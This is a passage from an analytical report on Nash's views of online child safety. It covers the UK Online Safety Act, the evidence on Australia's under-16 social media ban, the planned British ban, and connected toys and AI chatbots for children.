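But the Act does impose real design duties. Hishon and colleagues describe duties that cover a service's design, operation and use, and companies must reassess the risks before making a significant change to their algorithms. So by 2024 the disagreement was about emphasis. Much depends on Ofcom's codes, because following them is the safest way to comply. If Ofcom fills them with measures on feeds, the Act will work largely as a design law, however it was drafted.

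Woods is principal adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, which supports British campaigners and charities while Ofcom puts the law into practice. In its *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*, the Network defends the duty of care and recommends it to Australia, but also makes criticisms close to Nash and Felton's. It calls the British law a hybrid, says that sorting content into types draws attention towards takedowns, and concedes that harms such as addictive design fit badly.

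The network also cautions that nobody can separate systems from content entirely, because someone still has to decide what counts as self-harm material before a company can limit how often it recurs. It proposes that the regulator judge the process, including the number of moderators, their training and how appeals work. A company could then get some individual decisions wrong and still meet its duty.

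Nash and Felton also worried about political interference with Ofcom. Section 44 of the Act lets the Secretary of State direct Ofcom to change a draft code for reasons of public policy, national security or public safety, according to the encyclopedia article *Online Safety Act 2023*. Carnegie UK had asked the government to remove that power from the draft Bill, and its *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill* points out that ministers have no such power over the content of broadcasting regulation. Nash's unpaid seats on two Ofcom panels may incline her to protect the regulator, but the OSCE, a European security organisation that also monitors media freedom, likewise described the powers of ministers and Parliament as extensive. The risk is hard to test because a minister who can overrule a code may only need to tell Ofcom what the government wants.

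Other critics think the Act is too broad. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal it, whose main complaint was that small forums could not afford to comply. Gilbert tried the process and found an 84-page guide and a 33-page form. He sympathised with volunteers who gave up, but the lawyer Neil Brown had counted only 22 forums that closed, and at least two well-known ones had reopened after shutting temporarily. Gilbert also thinks the Act is worth having even though platforms will remove some legitimate posts, partly because people can post elsewhere, though that is little help to a teenager whose friends are all on one app.

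These critics do not really contradict Nash and Felton, because a law can cover too many services and still recognise too few harms. Nash and Felton themselves suggested tiers of duty based on a service's size and reach, but small services can be dangerous. When MPs debated the petition on 15 December 2025, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, described a small forum known for encouraging suicide, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Act 2023 Repeal*. Tiers based on size alone would give that forum the lightest duties, so the tiers must also be based on risk.

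Iptegrity's *Why the Online Safety Act is not fit for purpose*, by the policy writer Monica Horten, conflicts with this view. She argues that platforms can ultimately only suppress and restrict content, and that most of the problems behind the Act need action from health services, police and others offline. If she is right about platforms, systems-based regulation is mostly censorship. But a company can also turn off autoplay or make posts harder to forward, and neither change depends on the content. Her point about offline action is stronger, and Nash's panel made much the same point about pornography in 2015.

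### The first months of enforcement

The most visible change in 2025 was the arrival of age checks, which control access to a type of content. Nash and Felton's account predicts this, but the age checks only weakly support it. Ofcom had to start with some measure, and anyone can see an age check, whereas a company could change its feed for teenagers without outsiders noticing.

Some of the duties most relevant to large platforms had not started by December 2025, because Ofcom had not placed any service in the categories that carry extra duties, such as publishing annual transparency reports. It planned to release the register of these services in summer 2026. A better test would be whether Ofcom penalises a company for how its feed selects posts, without having to show that particular posts broke the rules. Researchers could also run test accounts registered to 14-year-olds and compare what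 the feeds send them before and after Ofcom changes a code of practice.

The Open University's *Would an under 16 social media ban be the big red button* asks whether politicians' calls to bar under-16s from social media show a loss of confidence in the Online Safety Act before it is fully in force.

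## Public arguments on social media bans, connected toys and AI chatbots

Australia was the first country to try such a ban. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Only the companies have this duty, and neither children nor parents face penalties. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), concentrated on ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

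Nash has written two short comments on social media bans for general readers. The first appeared on 23 January 2026, after 60 Labour MPs wrote to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, supporting a British ban. The second appeared on 16 June, the day after Starmer announced one. She was sceptical in January and firmly opposed by June. Between the two comments, she also changed her mind about what was happening in Australia.

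### Did Australian children lose their accounts?

In the January comment on the University of Oxford's news website, Nash wrote that companies seemed to have been "successful in removing access to under-16s", citing their closure of 4.7 million accounts. By June she was calling the Australian result a failure. In *Is banning under-16s from social media protection or exclusion?*, Nash (2026) cited a parent survey that she said showed about 70% of under-age children had kept their accounts. She was right to become more doubtful, but she somewhat misinterpreted both figures.

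The 4.7 million figure came from the companies, which had to answer eSafety's legally enforceable questions. It counts accounts, so a child who lost accounts on Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok is counted three times. In its March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), eSafety explained that some of the accounts may have been inactive. Where one login opens several services, a company might have blocked a child from a platform the child had never tried to use. eSafety warned readers not to infer from the figure whether any company had complied.

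The 70% comes from eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, carried out between 19 January and 2 February. Among parents whose child had previously had an account on a given platform, about 69% said the child still had it on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, compared with 64% for Facebook and 49% for YouTube. The 70% is therefore a share of earlier account holders on particular platforms, and half the children in the survey had no account before the restrictions. Across the whole sample, the share with an account on any of the ten platforms fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. "Failure" is a harsh word for a law that cut account holding by more than a third in under two months, even though many children kept their accounts.

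That survey depended on parents knowing what their children were doing. The newest evidence, eSafety's evaluation *Early days, early insights* (2026), also draws on children's own answers. With Stanford University's Social Media Lab, eSafety surveyed over 4,000 parents and children just before the ban and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. Account holding fell by about a fifth, less than in the parent survey. Use with or without an account barely changed, according to the evaluation's figures in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). In the table, the first row comes from the parent survey and the others from the evaluation.

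| Measure | Before the ban | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8 to 15 with an account, according to parents | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most kids their age used it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
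| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's use in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Nash predicted in June that a ban "won't stop determined teens", which is surely true, though most of the Australian children who kept their accounts didn't need to be determined. In both surveys, the most common reason was that the platform had not yet asked them to prove their age. Some of this delay may be innocent, since companies take longer to find children who gave a false age when signing up. Other practices are harder to excuse. At least one platform invited children who had truthfully said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. Some platforms offered face scans, which are least reliable for people close to 16, and some let users try ten or more times, although the recommended limit is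 five.

Nash acknowledged that "corporate compliance may yet improve". That will depend partly on the regulator, eSafety, which is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In July eSafety told a Senate inquiry that it was unlikely to win penalties in court because it could not compel companies to hand over key documents (Maguire, 2026, *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*). The Australian government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million.

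She also pointed out that children were reporting as much harm to eSafety as before, and the regulator saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and intimate images between early 2025 and early 2026. But most children who had accounts before the ban were still on the apps, so there was little reason to expect a drop. The number of complaints also depends on whether children dare to come forward, and eSafety had to reassure them that it would not report their accounts to the platforms.

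### What children might lose

Nash also expects some of the children whom a ban does remove from social media to move to services that are "less studied and less well-regulated". In the Australian evaluation, children did use messaging apps and online games more often after the ban. The share using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Holt (2026) noted in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Some activity has therefore moved, but Pinterest and chats with friends are not obviously more dangerous than TikTok.

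More worryingly, a third of parents did not know that their child had recently used social media, up from under a quarter. The rise was confined to parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Children who are not supposed to be on an app have good reason not to tell their parents that they use it. Naomi Lott, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK Government announcing a ban on social media* that children who run into trouble on a forbidden platform may be too scared to tell their parents.

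Nash also cited Australian research which found that teenagers whose accounts had closed had much more difficulty getting news and information. *Young People and Social Media Bans*, by Atherton, Hanckel and colleagues, lists reduced access to news among the drawbacks of bans. Nash thought restricting that access was "entirely counter-productive" when the UK was preparing to lower its voting age to 16. The ban would not cut off anyone old enough to vote, because people could open accounts at 16, so her argument has to be about preparing younger teenagers to vote. It still has some force, because British 12- to 15-year-olds who are interested in news use TikTok more than any other social media source.

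Social media can also be a source of support. Nash mentioned disabled and LGBTQ+ teenagers, who may find people like themselves online more easily than at school, and the chief executive of the Royal Society for Blind Children has voiced concern about the British plan. Early signs from Australia are mildly reassuring. Educators who advise eSafety reported in March that they had not seen the harm to vulnerable children that they had feared over the summer holidays. Their evidence is anecdotal, though, and a follow-up of about 1,000 families can show little about how losing an account affects blind teenagers.

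Nash noted that about 40% of 8- to 17-year-olds use online video to learn new things, pursue hobbies or do schoolwork. She called it "an extraordinary step" to cut off all access to YouTube. Australia's law doesn't go that far, because it bars children from having accounts but lets them watch without one. Nash could not have known in June how Britain would handle viewing without an account. In *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), the government described blocking platforms from "offering services to under-16s".

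Nash argued in January that teenagers get no chance to develop resilience if adults decide every risk for them. She offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to test while so many Australian children still have accounts. But eSafety plans to survey families again in late 2027, when children who were 14 at the start of the ban will have turned 16. Researchers could then compare their resilience with that of people who had accounts at 14.

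In January Nash also argued that the general fears behind bans are overstated. She accepted that some children suffer bullying or see violent and pornographic material, but wrote that large studies do not support the strongest claims about mental health. She added that teenagers who never use social media also tend to do worse. Like her own filter surveys, this last finding does not show cause, because teenagers who stay off social media may already be lonelier or poorer.

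### The case for a ban, and her alternatives

A parent who thinks 13 is too young for Snapchat can ban it at home, but if the rest of the class uses it, her child won't hear about weekend plans. A rule for everyone removes that problem, at least if most people follow it. The Australian figures suggest that this has begun to happen. Fewer parents feel pressure to go along with others, and fewer children think that those without social media are missing out. The share of children who believe most of their peers use it fell by 11 points, although actual use fell by only about four. Among parents whose child no longer had an account on some platform, 36% said the child had closed one voluntarily.

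This is what one would hope to see early on if habits are going to change slowly. Claire Haworth, a behavioural geneticist at the University of Bristol, told the Science Media Centre that the effects may differ greatly between teenagers who lose something they already have and younger children who grow up without it. The Australian government has always asked for patience. The Prime Minister of Australia's *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted* included the line "Change doesn't happen overnight". Nash conceded that it was "early days", and that at best a ban "may gradually shift practice and expectations". She did not try to weigh that benefit, which is the best argument for a ban, against the losses.

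*New rules to protect children online* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, reported that 9 in 10 parents in the British government's consultation also supported a ban. People with strong views are the most likely to answer a consultation, so the Australian evaluation may be a better guide to parents in general. About two-thirds of parents in that evaluation were at least somewhat supportive. Two-thirds of young people in the British consultation agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms, but Atherton and colleagues point out that this is not the same as supporting a ban on all of them.

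In January, Nash read the parents' support for a ban as a sign of a "trust gap", meaning that existing laws had not convinced them that anyone was looking after their children. She thought a ban might give them a greater sense of control without fixing what made them distrustful.

Nash wants full compliance with existing law (in Britain, mainly the Online Safety Act), "rich, inspiring content" and excellent teaching of digital literacy. The last two are compatible with a ban, and she did not say how much harm they would prevent. Full compliance is a real alternative, but it relies on the same companies that failed to ask Australian 14-year-olds their age. Nash acknowledged that it also needs age checks and that it is tough to assess whether companies are complying with such nuanced rules. A ban is at least easier to check, because the only question is whether a 14-year-old has an account.

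The evaluation provides little evidence for either side on children's wellbeing. Most children reported little or no change, and 65% said the restrictions had made no difference to them. Some of the rest felt less connected, and some felt safer or under less pressure. With so many accounts still open, it was too soon to expect much change.

### The British regulations

Starmer's June 2026 plan followed the Australian model, covering platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X but not messaging services such as WhatsApp. It went further than Australia by also restricting livestreaming and contact with strangers on other services, including games. The debate continued after the announcement, and the petition *Do not ban social media for under 16s*, on the UK Parliament's website, had gathered 217,682 signatures by the time it closed in August.

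The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December, after Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), platforms must use "highly-effective age checks" to keep under-16s out from 26 May 2027. The rules apply to services that show users other people's posts and have either an infinite feed or both a prominent way to interact with other users and persuasive features such as likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms. The government expects the rules to cover Discord and Pinterest as well as better-known platforms, and Ofcom will publish the list in May. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

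A platform can escape the ban by dropping the features in question, as Self (2026) explains in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*. The British ban is therefore partly a rule about design, which is what Nash and Felton asked for in 2023. Nash's June comment came too early to take this exemption into account. If a company gives up its infinite feed and recommendations to keep its 14-year-old users, the rule will have been useful without excluding anyone. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat MP, sees the exemption as a loophole and expects some platforms to recategorise themselves. She also complained that children would still be able to scroll without an account. This would concern anyone worried about feeds, but it would also let children keep watching the educational videos that Nash worried they would lose.

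The government has promised more regulations by May 2027. They would stop companies from offering infinite feeds to people without accounts. They would also restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on any service that offers them, unless the company can show that these features are safe. Those restrictions would help with Nash's worry about children moving elsewhere, because they would also cover smaller apps. For 16- and 17-year-olds, overnight curfews would apply and autoplay would be off unless they chose otherwise, which would make the change from no account to full access more gradual.

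### Connected toys and the "algorithmic child"

In an earlier project, Nash studied connected devices without screens, such as talking teddy bears, smart speakers and cots that monitor a sleeping baby. She presented the work in a 2019 Oxford lecture, *Connected cots, talking teddies and the rise of the algorithmic child*, and again in London in January 2020. The main publication, Nash, Davies and Mishkin's working paper *Digital Safety in the Era of Connected Cots and Talking Teddies* (2019), examines how the companies that make these products handle privacy, security and parental consent. The Oak Foundation funded the paper.

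Connected toys carry some familiar risks. Germany banned a doll called My Friend Cayla because anyone within Bluetooth range could use it to listen or talk to a child. The makers of CloudPets stuffed animals kept children's voice recordings in an unsecured database, which outsiders accessed. Nash and colleagues argued that safety advice for families, which had focused on what children see and whom they meet online, should also cover what happens to their data.

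Their other argument is more speculative, as they acknowledged. Suppose a baby wears a smart sock that measures her heart rate and sends it to her father's phone. He may start checking the phone instead of the baby, and trusting a normal reading over his own sense that she looks unwell. Later, a school might judge her by her scores from a learning app. The "algorithmic child" is this partial picture, built from whatever a company has chosen to record, and the worry is that adults will come to rely on it more than on their own knowledge of the child. Nash has accepted that there is little evidence so far that such devices directly harm children, so the idea is best taken as a warning about a habit that could form.

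In her 2020 University of Oxford interview, Nash raised a different problem with voice assistants. A Google search offers a choice of sources, but "if you ask Alexa, you get a one-word answer". Digital literacy lessons teach children to compare sources, which they can't do if they hear only one answer and don't know where it came from. Nash wanted more research into what this would mean. She advised parents to read other buyers' reviews of a connected toy, then read the instructions and secure the settings before handing it over.

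She also told the interviewer that every new technology sets off a moral panic, and that people once worried that women would spend all day chatting on the telephone. Her scepticism about panics predates the evidence on bans. This is relevant context when she writes that fears about social media are overstated, but it doesn't make her scepticism wrong.

### AI chatbots

Nash has said very little in public about AI. The June 2026 plan would also bar under-18s from intimate or romantic conversations with AI chatbots. Her comment on the plan describes this measure without arguing for or against it. Readers may confuse her comment with the University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children*, in which Madeline Reinecke, a researcher in the Department of Psychiatry, calls the age limit reasonable but narrow. Nash has not endorsed that view.

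Nash and Katya Hertog were the guests on *The digital lives of children*, a December 2024 podcast episode from the Oxford Internet Institute. Its listed topics are children's technology use, parental controls and regulation. Its keywords include "AI", perhaps because Hertog studies AI and housework. Nash does not appear to have made any public statement about AI alignment or catastrophic risks from AI.
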